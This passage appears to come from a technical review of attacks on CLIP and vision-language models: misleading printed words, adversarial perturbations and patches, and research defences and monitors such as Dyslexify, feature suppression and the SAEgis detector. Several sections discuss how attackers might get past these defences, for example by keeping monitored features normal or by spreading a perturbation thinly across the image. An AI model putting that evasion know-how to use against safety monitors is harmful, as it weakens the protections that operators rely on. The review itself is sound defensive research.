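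The fifth column of the table shows a much simpler defence, which finds text with an ordinary text detector and blurs it before CLIP receives the image. It did better than Dyslexify at every size, by almost 11 points for the Giant model, and hardly changed the results on clean images. The detector has to run on every image, whereas cancelling heads adds no work after the initial search. For someone who only wants correct labels, blurring is the stronger defence in this test. The head experiment is useful mainly because it shows how the word reaches the output.

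Dyslexify also works on attacks that played no part in choosing the heads. Lu and colleagues tested it on a base-size OpenCLIP, where it raised accuracy from 70% to 89% on the handwritten SCAM notes and from 24% to 57% on the attacks composed by a model. It corrected 58% of the errors the attacks caused. Hufe and colleagues also tried it on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Printing a misleading label on the pictures lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%.

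### Moving attention back to the class token

Hufe and colleagues ran a further test of whether the chosen heads cause the errors. Instead of cancelling a head, they changed how it divides its attention. They fixed the weight that the class token gives to itself at a value $\alpha$ and rescaled its weights on the patches to share the rest:

$$A^{\alpha}=\left[\alpha,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\right].$$

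The first entry is the weight on the class token. $A^{*}$ lists the original weights on the patches, and the division rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a head originally gives 0.2 to the class token and 0.8 to the patches, including 0.6 to those with lettering. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the patches share 0.4, of which the lettered ones get 0.3. With $\alpha = 1$, the patches get no weight.

Raising $\alpha$ weakened the attack and made the correct label more probable, while lowering it gave the printed word more influence. (The equation and main text of the paper both give this direction, although one figure caption gives the opposite.) The picture and the rest of the network's weights stayed the same, so the change in the answer must come from the attention of these heads.

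The heads seem to make a similar adjustment by themselves. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the image is relevant to that head. In the base-size model, the head with the highest typographic score, in layer 6, put more weight on the patches when an image contained text and more on the class token when it didn't. Its total weight on the patches separated attacked from clean images with a ROC-AUC of 0.887, meaning that a random attacked image had a higher total than a random clean one 89% of the time.

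A monitor could use that single number as a signal with little compute, but a high value indicates text, which isn't necessarily an attack. One group of unaltered photographs also had high values, and these pictures contained watermarks and copyright notices.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get past the defence. They consider such attacks infeasible because text is not differentiable, so an attacker can't optimise it with gradients. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever works best. A natural starting point would be the 43% of composed attacks on which the defended model still answered wrongly.

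### One dictionary for each head

The typographic attention score measures where a head attends but not what it copies from there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, examined what heads copy by training a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each head. An ordinary dictionary receives the combined output of a layer, so one of its features may depend on several heads. Here each encoder receives the output of one head, so each feature belongs to a single head. A shared decoder combines the features to predict what the whole attention step adds to the token. They trained such dictionaries on the last fifth of the layers in five OpenCLIP models and used two scores to identify the heads that deal with text.

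The first is the Clarity Score. For each feature, it takes the $N$ images that activate the feature most and averages the similarity of their CLIP vectors $v_i$ over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

The top images for an ear feature would all show animals, so their vectors would be similar and the score would be high. A feature for lettering might fire on a perfume bottle, a book cover and a watermarked landscape, which have nothing else in common. In the base-size model, two features for text scored 0.23 and 0.27, while two for objects scored 0.70 and 0.72. A head counts as a text head if its features' average score is more than one standard deviation below the layer's average. The procedure doesn't need labels or images with added text.

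The second score, the normalized Text Attribution Score, does use added text. Liu and colleagues print a word in a strip along one side of each image, so they know which patches contain it. If $a_t$ is the class token's attention to token $t$, and $g_t$ measures how well the content copied from that token matches the feature, then the head's total contribution to the feature is $b=\sum_t a_t g_t$. A small increase in the head's attention score for token $t$ changes this total at the rate

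$$a_t\,(g_t-b).$$

Suppose a lettered patch and a patch of sky each receive 0.3 of the attention, and the class token receives the other 0.4. If $g_t$ is 2 for the lettering and 0 for the other two, then $b$ is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The lettered patch scores 0.3 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.42, and the sky scores 0.3 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.18, which the method sets to zero. An attention score would be the same for both patches. Liu and colleagues average the positive values over the lettered patches and over the remaining patches, then divide the first average by the sum of the two. The result is 1 if only the lettering supports the feature. The score requires no class labels, but they chose the cutoff for selecting heads using a small sample of attacked images.

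In the late layers of all five models, heads with a low Clarity Score tended to have a high Text Attribution Score. This agreement is encouraging because the first score comes from comparing whole images and the second from tracing a feature to particular patches.

It is less clear whether these heads respond to words or just to marks that look like writing. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the new Text Attribution Score rankings of the heads had a correlation with the original rankings of 0.98 in the base-size model and 0.79 in the Huge model. The score therefore identifies heads that respond to the form of writing. These heads may still pass on which word it is, and some part of the network must do so, since the probes could identify the word from the class token. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) studied the same question using pairs of words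 that look different but mean the same, and pairs that look alike but differ in meaning, and found that representations of spelling and meaning compete in the early layers.

### How well the per-head method works

To suppress a text head, Liu and colleagues used the rescaling of Hufe and colleagues with $\alpha = 1$, so that the class token takes nothing from the patches through that head. They compared the result with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method by Azuma and Matsui that changes only the text side of CLIP by inserting a learned token before each class name. Three of the benchmarks consist largely of photographs of objects with misleading words on notes: RTA-100 with 1,000 images, Disentangling with fewer than 200, and PAINT with 110. For the fourth, an image editor added text such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks to photographs from ImageNet-100. The table gives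 the average accuracy over the five models, in percent:

| Method | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
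| Clarity Score, adaptive | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text Attribution Score, adaptive | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The largest gain was 46.9 points, for the Huge model on Disentangling with heads chosen by the Clarity Score. Disentangling is a small benchmark, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 to 54 points. The smallest gain among the non-adaptive versions was 4.5 points, for the Large model on PAINT.

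On the Large model, one of the two older methods was best on all four benchmarks, which the averages don't show. On PAINT with that model, Dyslexify reached 79.6%, while the better of the two new methods reached 67.3%. The Dyslexify row comes from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. With the figures Hufe and colleagues published, Dyslexify averages 72.2% on PAINT, slightly ahead of both new methods.

Cancelling attention heads at random can also improve accuracy on attacked images, so Liu and colleagues used random sets as a control. For each model, they drew 20 sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. On average, cancelling these random sets changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model, and the best draws gained 12 to 17 points. The chosen heads beat the best random draw in every model, although by only 0.2 points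 in the largest model. Random sets also lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 4 to 12 points, much more than the chosen heads did.

Part of this can be done without the dictionaries. As a reference, Liu and colleagues suppressed each head alone and measured how much accuracy this restored. In both models they tested, a simple ranking by gradients, which uses no dictionary, agreed with this reference better than the Text Attribution Score did. The Clarity Score, however, benefits from separate encoders. In the base-size model, its correlation with the reference fell from 0.71 to 0.49 when all the heads shared a single dictionary.

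The score can also fail because of text in the images used to compute it. When those images all carried one of the same five words, the correlation dropped from 0.61 to 0.17 in the base-size model and from 0.28 to zero in the Huge model. CLIP gives similar vectors to pictures with the same word on them, so the top images of a text feature were scored as similar. Comparing the same images with DINOv2, which was trained without text, avoided the problem.

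### Acting only when a head is unusually active

Suppressing heads on every image costs some accuracy on pictures without text. The loss was usually under one point, but reached 3.3 points in the largest model with the Clarity Score. Liu and colleagues therefore added an adaptive version, which measures the length $\varphi$ of the vector that each chosen head adds to the class token. They recorded the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this length on images without text, and suppressed the head only if

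$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta .$$

This reduced the 3.3-point loss to 0.4 and kept most of the protection. Accuracy under attack fell by up to 5.6 points on average, as the table shows.

The limit set by $\theta$ is sometimes too low to pick out only unusually active heads. The researchers chose $\theta$ separately for each model and score, and in four of the ten cases the best value was 0.25. If the lengths followed a normal distribution, a head would exceed that limit on about 40% of images without any text. In those cases, the small drop in performance on clean images is probably due as much to the heads being dispensable as to the intervention being rare.

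The method did much less for complete vision-language models. Many of these pass all the patch tokens to the language model, so the lettering can still reach it when the class token is protected. Liu and colleagues therefore set the chosen heads' whole output to zero in the image networks of seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. The Gemma and Qwen models gained about one to two and a half points under attack, and the InternVL models did not change noticeably. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, zeroing random heads worked as well as zeroing the chosen ones on all but the hardest questions. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains for several such models on the same benchmark, also by editing the image network without training, so the small effect may be specific to Liu and colleagues'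 method.

### Suppressing features instead of heads

Joseph and colleagues intervened on dictionary features in the last layer of a base-size CLIP with 32-pixel patches. They compared ImageNet-100 photographs with copies with misleading words printed on them, and selected the features whose average activation was at least 1 higher on the copies. They then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already selected. This gave 495 of 49,152 features, about 1%. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points.

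The results on attacked images, as the share of correct answers, were:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Feature suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

For feature suppression alone, the paper's table doesn't support the abstract's claim of state-of-the-art performance on typographic attacks. Defense-Prefix leads on two of the three benchmarks, and feature suppression leads on PAINT by 0.01, or about one picture out of 110. The table better supports the claim for the two methods combined, which rank first or tie for first on all three benchmarks. They combine easily because feature suppression changes the image network and Defense-Prefix changes the input to the text network.

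Suppressing features and cancelling heads are difficult to compare because the starting models differ. The base-size model that Hufe and colleagues used improved from 56% to 68% on RTA-100, from 58% to 73% on PAINT and from 54% to 85% on Disentangling. These gains are larger than those from suppressing features on all three, but the model also started from lower accuracy on the first two. Where the intervention takes place may also matter. In the last layer, the class token already mixes information about the word with information about the object, so suppression has to remove the word from that mixture. Cancelling a head can keep information about the word from reaching the class token. Running both interventions on the same model would show how much the location matters.

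### The cost when the task is to read

All these defences make the model less able to use text, which is harmful when the user is asking about the text. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss on IIIT5K, a collection of cropped pictures of words, by having CLIP pick the right word from a list. Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points, depending on the model and the length of the list. With the shorter list, the base-size model dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% and the Large model from 65.8% to 35.5%. The researchers advise against using their models wherever reading text is useful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same trade-off but have not measured it.

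The adaptive version leaves pictures without text mostly alone, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a pharmacy sign could activate the heads just as a misleading sticker does. Defences are usually checked for side effects by measuring accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, which can't reveal this damage because few of them require reading text. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) introduces a benchmark that pairs two versions of the same scene, one where the model must read the text and one where it must ignore it. Recent vision-language models and existing defences failed to do both well.

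Lu and colleagues propose a defence that takes the question into account and needs no access to the model's internals. The model first picks out any text that could influence its answer. An image editor replaces that text with irrelevant words in two different ways, and the model answers the question for both edited pictures. If the two answers agree, the defence uses that answer; otherwise, it uses the model's answer to the original picture. For a clock with "taxi" written beside it, both edited pictures should lead to the answer "clock". If the question is what a shop sign says, the two edited pictures should lead to different answers, so the defence keeps the original one.

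This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by attacks in four models. On questions that required reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept 80% of its original score, compared with 40% when a single edit decided the answer. Some of the remaining loss may come from questions where both edits lead to the same wrong answer. For example, if the question is whether a door is marked "exit", replacing that word with any two other words gives "no" both times.

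CLIP's image network cannot make this distinction because it receives only the picture, not the question. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) also gives the image network a written instruction, so the same photograph can produce a vector for the object or for the lettering. On ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong class in the middle, an instruction to ignore the text made the model more robust.

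## What do adversarial perturbations do to dictionary features?

When an object has a sticky note on it with "taxi" written on it, CLIP reads the word correctly but wrongly uses it to label the object. An adversarial perturbation can make the model classify a photograph of a cat as a bus without adding either a bus or the word "bus" to the picture.

Blurring also affects misleading text and adversarial perturbations differently. Misleading text kept most of its effect when Lu and colleagues slightly blurred it or changed its appearance in other ways. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) describes a similar test on perturbations, which filtered the fine detail out of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared CLIP's image vectors before and after. The vectors of clean photographs and photographs with random noise stayed stable even under strong filtering, while those of attacked photographs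 changed abruptly. The effect of the perturbations therefore depends on fine detail. Superposition is one explanation of how such faint detail can change an answer.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. Vectors of 768 numbers allow at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents thousands of features, some of their directions must overlap. This usually does little harm, because few features are active at once.

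The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Let the directions be (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "bus" and (0.71, −0.71) for "lamp". The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the current vector. For a picture of a cat, the vector is (1, 0). An attacker can move it by a distance of 0.2:

| Change to the vector | Cat | Bus | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
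| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 towards "bus" | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 away from "lamp" | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

The lamp readout is 0.71 even though there is no lamp, because overlapping directions interfere. The last row is more surprising, since it shows that an attacker who wants the answer "bus" does better by removing evidence for a lamp than by adding evidence for a bus. Moving away from "lamp" reduces the gap between "cat" and "bus" to 0.72, while moving the same distance towards "bus" reduces it only to 0.80.

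In a large network, many small overlaps can add up. Suppose an attacker can change each input feature by at most 0.05. If the target feature overlaps with nothing, its readout changes by at most 0.05. If it overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, changing them too can add 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, making the total change eleven times as large. Random noise rarely causes such a large change because its effects on the target mostly cancel out.

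### Do attacks exploit the overlaps?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this explanation on small networks whose features they knew in advance. Each input contained one group of numbers per class, and the correct class was the one whose group had the largest sum. The network had to pass the input through fewer dimensions than there were classes. After each attack, the researchers could recompute the sums to check that the correct class had not changed.

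They derived the most efficient way to turn class $j$ into class $k$. The attacker should change input $i$ in proportion to

$$\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (v_k - v_j),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of that input's feature. For the cat and the bus, this gives −1 for "cat", 1 for "bus" and −1.41 for "lamp". The lamp's direction matters: if it were (0.71, 0.71), its value would be zero and the best attack would ignore it.

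The researchers then ran a standard attack that uses the network's gradients but not this formula. Its perturbations had an average cosine similarity to the predicted ones of 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of zero. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 75.8% for four classes to 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced a real error.

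The overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the training data forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with only 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

The evidence from vision transformers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, with a narrow layer just before the classifier. They used the overlaps between class directions in this layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of the classes it was not aimed at. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Overlap in the last layer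 thus helps to predict how an attack affects other classes' scores, but reducing it there does little to stop the attack. The remaining vulnerability may come from overlaps in earlier layers or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues also successfully attacked networks that had learned modular arithmetic without superposition, so they regard superposition as a sufficient but not a necessary cause of vulnerability.

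### Ten thousand attacked images in CLIP

In a preliminary experiment in the same study, the researchers used the public dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues to examine features in a base-size CLIP with 32-pixel patches. They made 10,000 pairs of images, each with a photograph and a successfully attacked copy in which no pixel value had changed by more than 0.02 (about 5 brightness levels out of 255, if the values run from 0 to 1). As a control, they also made copies with random noise.

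They first passed the network's activity at one layer through the autoencoder and let the network continue from the reconstruction. Without this step, accuracy was 100% on the originals, 0% on the attacked copies and 98% on the noisy ones. With it, accuracy in percent was:

| Layer | Original | Attacked | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 2 | 98 |
| 5 | 99 | 1 | 98 |
| 8 | 99 | 1 | 98 |
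| 11 | 86 | 11 | 85 |

Reconstruction therefore does not restore accuracy. The 11% at layer 11 is weak evidence of even a small repair, because the reconstruction there also spoiled 14% of the answers on original images. Some attacked images may lie just across the boundary between two classes, where any disturbance could push them back. Adding random vectors of the same length as the reconstruction error would test this.

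Since the model's answer stays wrong after reconstruction, the dictionary's features probably carry much of what misleads it. This inference assumes that the reconstruction replaced all the tokens, because any that kept their original vectors could carry the attack forward by themselves. The result matters for monitoring because the features would be useless for finding the attack if the dictionary had filtered it out.

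Stevinson and colleagues next compared which features were active on the original, attacked and noisy versions. They plotted the number of active features, their average strength and the overlap between the active sets, but gave no figures for how many features appear, vanish or persist at each layer. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of shared features divided by the number active in either version. For example, if the original and attacked versions each had 400 active features and shared 300, then 100 would have vanished, 100 would have appeared, and the similarity would be 300/500 = 0.6.

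These counts depend on the threshold for calling a feature active, and the researchers tried both 0.1 and 0.001. At 0.1, a feature that drops from 0.11 to 0.09 counts as vanished. The researchers also averaged the patch tokens, so the higher threshold could miss a feature that fired strongly on a single patch.

### Can a dictionary trained on clean images describe altered ones?

A dictionary learns directions that are useful for rebuilding ordinary images. An attack can change a token along those directions, which strengthens or weakens familiar features. It can also move the token in a direction that no feature represents, and that part of the change ends up in the reconstruction error.

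*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* describes an attack that combined familiar features in a new way and made the convolutional network ResNet-50 classify a border collie as a sea slug. The paper traces the error through concepts found by clustering the network's activity, not with a sparse autoencoder. The attack reused a strong concept for black and white stripes, which normally came from the dog's fur, and added a weak one for the wrinkles of a sea slug. In lower layers, the contributing concepts were ordinary, such as white fur and a rounded ear. This is a single image, but it suggests that a monitor may have to look for unusual combinations of features, because each one could look normal by itself.

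In a larger test, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. They trained a dictionary only on clean recordings, then switched an adversarial patch on and off while the robot worked. An adversarial patch is a small area of the image that an attacker fills with a computed pattern, and it need not line up with the model's patch grid. The activations of several features rose and fell with the adversarial patch, so a dictionary's features can respond to an attack that was absent from its training data.

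These features also have ordinary functions. When Horiba and colleagues suppressed one of them constantly in the model π0.5, the robot's success rate without any attack fell from 54.4% to 35.2%. They therefore suppressed it only when a separate detector detected an attack. With the adversarial patch appearing ten times per task, this raised success from 26.0% to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of what was lost to the attack. Success was only 29.2% when they used the true timing of the attack instead of the detector, so chance probably accounts for a few points in these figures. Evidently, either most of the attack's effect does not depend on this one feature, or suppressing the feature does too much damage to restore performance.

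Attackers may also be able to target the dictionary itself. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that small input changes can alter the dictionary features detected in several language models, and warns that someone could use this to hide harmful outputs. If image dictionaries have the same weakness, an attacker who knows which features a monitor like SAEgis relies on could try to keep their activations normal.

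Reconstruction error can reveal changes that don't show up in the features, though perhaps only large ones. Suppose a dictionary fails to reconstruct 18% of a token's squared length on a clean photograph, and an attack adds a component a fifth as long as the token, at right angles to the token and to everything the dictionary can represent. The unreconstructed share rises only to about 21%, which could easily be within the normal variation between photographs. If the attack instead moves the token along dictionary directions, the error may not rise at all.

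The table for the CLIP experiment gives accuracies but not reconstruction errors, so it doesn't show how often each case occurs. A direct test would compare reconstruction error on clean, noisy and attacked copies of the same photographs, separately for the class token and the patches. No one seems to have published this comparison for vision transformers.

### What changes after adversarial training

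If overlapping features cause the vulnerability, adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels, should reduce the overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found this reduction in small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. After adversarial training, the networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison an ordinary network had about twice as much interference as a robust one. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but dictionaries with the same number of active features reconstructed its more robust versions better, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

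*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, which are useful on clean data but easy for an attacker to change. In a toy dataset with 30 robust and 70 non-robust features, adversarially trained networks dropped all the non-robust features and no others at all four sparsity levels. But the set-up made this outcome likely. Under the paper's settings, an attack could shift a single feature by roughly 1, while a non-robust feature never exceeded 0.2, so a network that kept such features would mostly have reproduced the attacker's noise.

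The pattern also fails in some larger tests. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a network uses in effect. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation in a dictionary, their estimate is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Adversarial training lowered $F$ when the task was hard for the size of the network, but raised it when the task was easy. The networks still became more robust when $F$ rose, so reducing superposition is not the only way to make a network robust.

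*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study for vision transformers. Despite its title, it used blurred or noisy images, not computed attacks. A base-size model was fine-tuned on 10,000 such images at a time. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but made almost no difference on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur.

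The entropy of a token's attention weights measures how widely the token spreads its attention. In the earliest layers, this entropy was lower for altered images than for the originals, and in later layers it was higher. For blur, the increase was largest in the model that had not been fine-tuned. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning may help the model focus on specific patches fits the direction given here. For noise, fine-tuning made a difference mainly around layers 2 to 5.

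The dictionary features hardly reflected the improvement in robustness. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues trained dictionaries on the second-to-last layer of each model, using clean and altered images together, and compared each patch's features with those of the same patch after blurring. The cosine similarities had nearly the same distribution in the original and fine-tuned models. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gain may not come from fundamentally different representations.

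The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows how much blur changes the features, not which features the model has. The comparison also covers patches, whereas the classifier uses the class token. When the researchers applied the classifier to the class token at earlier layers, it predicted the right class at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning may therefore improve how the class token collects information from patches, while barely changing the patches themselves. Nobody seems to have made the same before-and-after comparison for computed attacks on a vision transformer.

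### Where in the image do the changes occur?

A perturbation must enter through the patches, because the class token starts with the same values for every image. It can affect the class token only after attention carries information there from the patches. From then on, the change could grow in any token.

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) traced the effect of adversarial perturbations through a base-size vision transformer, using 500 pairs of clean and attacked images. The class token stayed very similar to its clean version in layers 0 to 2, diverged gradually in layers 3 to 8, and changed sharply in layers 9 to 11. The patches changed similarly. In the first three layers, 80% to 100% of the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean versions. The attention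 and MLP outputs then diverged from their clean versions with depth, while the residual stream changed less.

The attack in this study aimed to make the final class token match that of another image, so a large change in the class token in late layers was certain. An attack aimed at the patches might develop differently. The results also pool all patches, so we can't tell whether every patch changed slightly or a few changed a lot. Nor can we tell which dictionary features changed, because the results describe whole vectors.

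More is known about location when the attack covers a small area. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, replaced whole patches in images divided into 196 patches. A computed pattern in one patch fooled the small DeiT, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 61.5% of the time, and patterns in two patches fooled it 95.4% of the time. Ordinary damage such as blur or noise was far less harmful, and the model failed on only 1.8% of images with 32 damaged patches.

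Attention partly explains the difference, since it moved towards the computed patterns and away from ordinary damage. According to *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), attacks can exploit the dot product between queries and keys to draw attention to a chosen patch. The shift was moderate on average in the first study, in which Gu, Tresp and Qin measured how sensitive the model's output was to each pixel. About 2% of the total sensitivity fell inside the attacked square, roughly four times what it would be if sensitivity were spread evenly across the image. The square's position had little effect on the attack's success rate.

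A perturbation that covers a small area can still alter many tokens. *XSPA* (2026) describes perturbations confined to a thin X, which cut the accuracy of four CLIP-type models to between 30% and 64%. On a 16 by 16 grid, an X running from corner to corner would cross about 32 patches. Such an attack is more spread out than a single altered square but less so than a faint change to the whole image, and a monitor that looks for one conspicuous patch might miss it.

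No study seems to have recorded dictionary features token by token on clean and attacked copies of an image when the attack makes faint changes to the whole image, so it is unknown whether the feature changes spread evenly over the patches or gather on a few tokens, such as high-norm tokens or registers. High-norm tokens can jump to other patches when the image shifts by a single patch. If a perturbation also made them jump, a monitor would register large feature changes at both the old and new patches, which may be unrelated to the attack's target. Adding random noise of the same size to clean copies would show how often such jumps happen without an attack.

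## Which tokens should a monitor read, and how should it combine them?

SAEgis, the monitor for vision-language models, reads every image token and averages across them. Averaging suits adversarial perturbations, which change the whole image slightly, but it can hide a word that covers only a few patches.

### How SAEgis works

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes how SAEgis was built. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. These places were spread across the image network, the language model and the projection layer, which turns the image network's vectors into input for the language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 64 active on each token. The first block of the image network, a later block and the projection layer worked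 best, and the main version of SAEgis averages its readings from these three.

To find features that respond to attacks, the researchers ran 800 clean and 100 attacked images through the model. For each image, they gave feature $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i=\max_t a_{i,t}\cdot\log(1+n_i),$$

where $a_{i,t}$ is its strength on image token $t$ and $n_i$ is the number of image tokens on which it is active. They averaged the scores over each group of images and kept the 256 features whose average rose most under attack.

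The logarithm stops widespread features from dominating the selection. Suppose a word raises one feature to 5 on six of 256 patches, while a perturbation raises another feature to 0.2 on all of them. The word's feature scores 5 × ln 7 = 9.7, and the perturbation's feature scores 0.2 × ln 257 = 1.1. If we multiplied by the number of patches instead, the scores would be 30 and 51, and the perturbation's feature would rank higher.

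SAEgis uses this score only to choose features. The alarm itself depends on how many of the chosen features are active on the average image token:

$$N(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\mathbf 1\big(a_{i,t}>0\big),$$

where $T$ is the set of image tokens. This count ignores strength. With 256 image tokens, the six tokens under a word could contribute at most 6 × 64/256 = 1.5 to $N$, even if every feature active on them were a chosen one. A perturbation that activated just two chosen features on every token would contribute 2. The selection can therefore favour a strong local feature that the alarm then hardly registers.

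SAEgis flags an image when $N$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold without using attacked images, choosing a value that 2% of 100 separate clean images would exceed.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The tests covered three attacks, SSA-CWA and the newer M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The images came from two collections of everyday pictures (NIPS17 and LLaVA) and one of medical images. The researchers compared SAEgis with two other detectors. The first, a "dense" detector, averages the model's ordinary vectors for an image and checks whether the result is closer to the average for clean images or for attacked ones. The second, an earlier method called PIP, gives the model an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention maps.

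The SAEgis paper gives precision, the share of alarms that were correct, instead of false-alarm rates. Each test used 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so the false alarms can be worked out. If a detector finds all 100 attacks with a precision of 81.9%, for example, it must also have flagged 22 clean images. The table gives the average share of attacks detected, followed by the average share of clean images flagged, in percent:

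| Detector | Same images and attack | New image collection | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0 / 2.2 | 96.2 / 7.8 | 95.8 / 1.3 |
| SAEgis, projection layer only | 89.9 / 1.7 | 85.3 / 7.5 | 40.7 / 2.0 |
| Dense, three layers | 98.6 / 2.4 | 99.9 / 47.4 | 96.8 / 0.7 |
| PIP | 92.4 / 2.0 | 70.4 / 2.0 | 83.2 / 2.0 |

SAEgis has its main advantage on new image collections, where it flagged an average of 7.8% of clean images and the dense detector flagged almost half. Its rate ranged from 1% to 22%. The highest rate came from choosing the features and threshold on medical images and testing on NIPS17 photographs attacked with FOA-Attack. Clean images of an unfamiliar kind can activate more of the chosen features, as the researchers observed when they moved from everyday to medical images. Resetting the threshold on clean images from the new source should help.

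PIP flagged exactly two clean images in each of the 27 tests. A threshold set on other images would usually give counts that vary more, so PIP's false-alarm rates may not be comparable with the rest.

To test detection of new attacks, the researchers chose features using SSA-CWA and tested them on M-Attack and FOA-Attack. The projection layer alone missed most attacks, while the first block alone detected 83% to 98%. The researchers suggest that fine texture varies less between attacks than the later features do. But M-Attack and FOA-Attack activated almost the same features in the first block, so the results are closer to a test on one new kind of attack than on two. The tables also compare attacked images only with clean ones. A feature that responds to fine texture might also respond to camera noise or heavy image compression, and adding random noise to clean images would test this.

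The researchers also tried using the dictionary's reconstruction error as the alarm, but it barely differed between clean and attacked images. This is consistent with the attacks moving tokens mostly along directions in the dictionary.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 images include 100 attacks. A detector with a 96% detection rate finds 96 of them but also flags about 2,000 clean images, so roughly 95% of its alarms are false.

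None of the attacks in these tests used written words, which the first block would probably register only as stripes and curves.

### Mean or maximum?

A monitor usually has one reading per token and must combine them into one number per image, a step called pooling. The mean and the maximum are the simplest rules, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several compromises between them for language models. One averages the readings in a sliding window and takes the highest average. Another, softmax pooling, is an average that gives more weight to higher readings.

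Applied to the patch grid, these rules give very different results for the word and the perturbation. In the table, the word covers a block of two by three patches, every patch not mentioned reads zero, and the last column adds a single stray reading:

| Rule | Word: 5 on 6 patches | Perturbation: 0.2 on all 256 | Stray reading: 5 on 1 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
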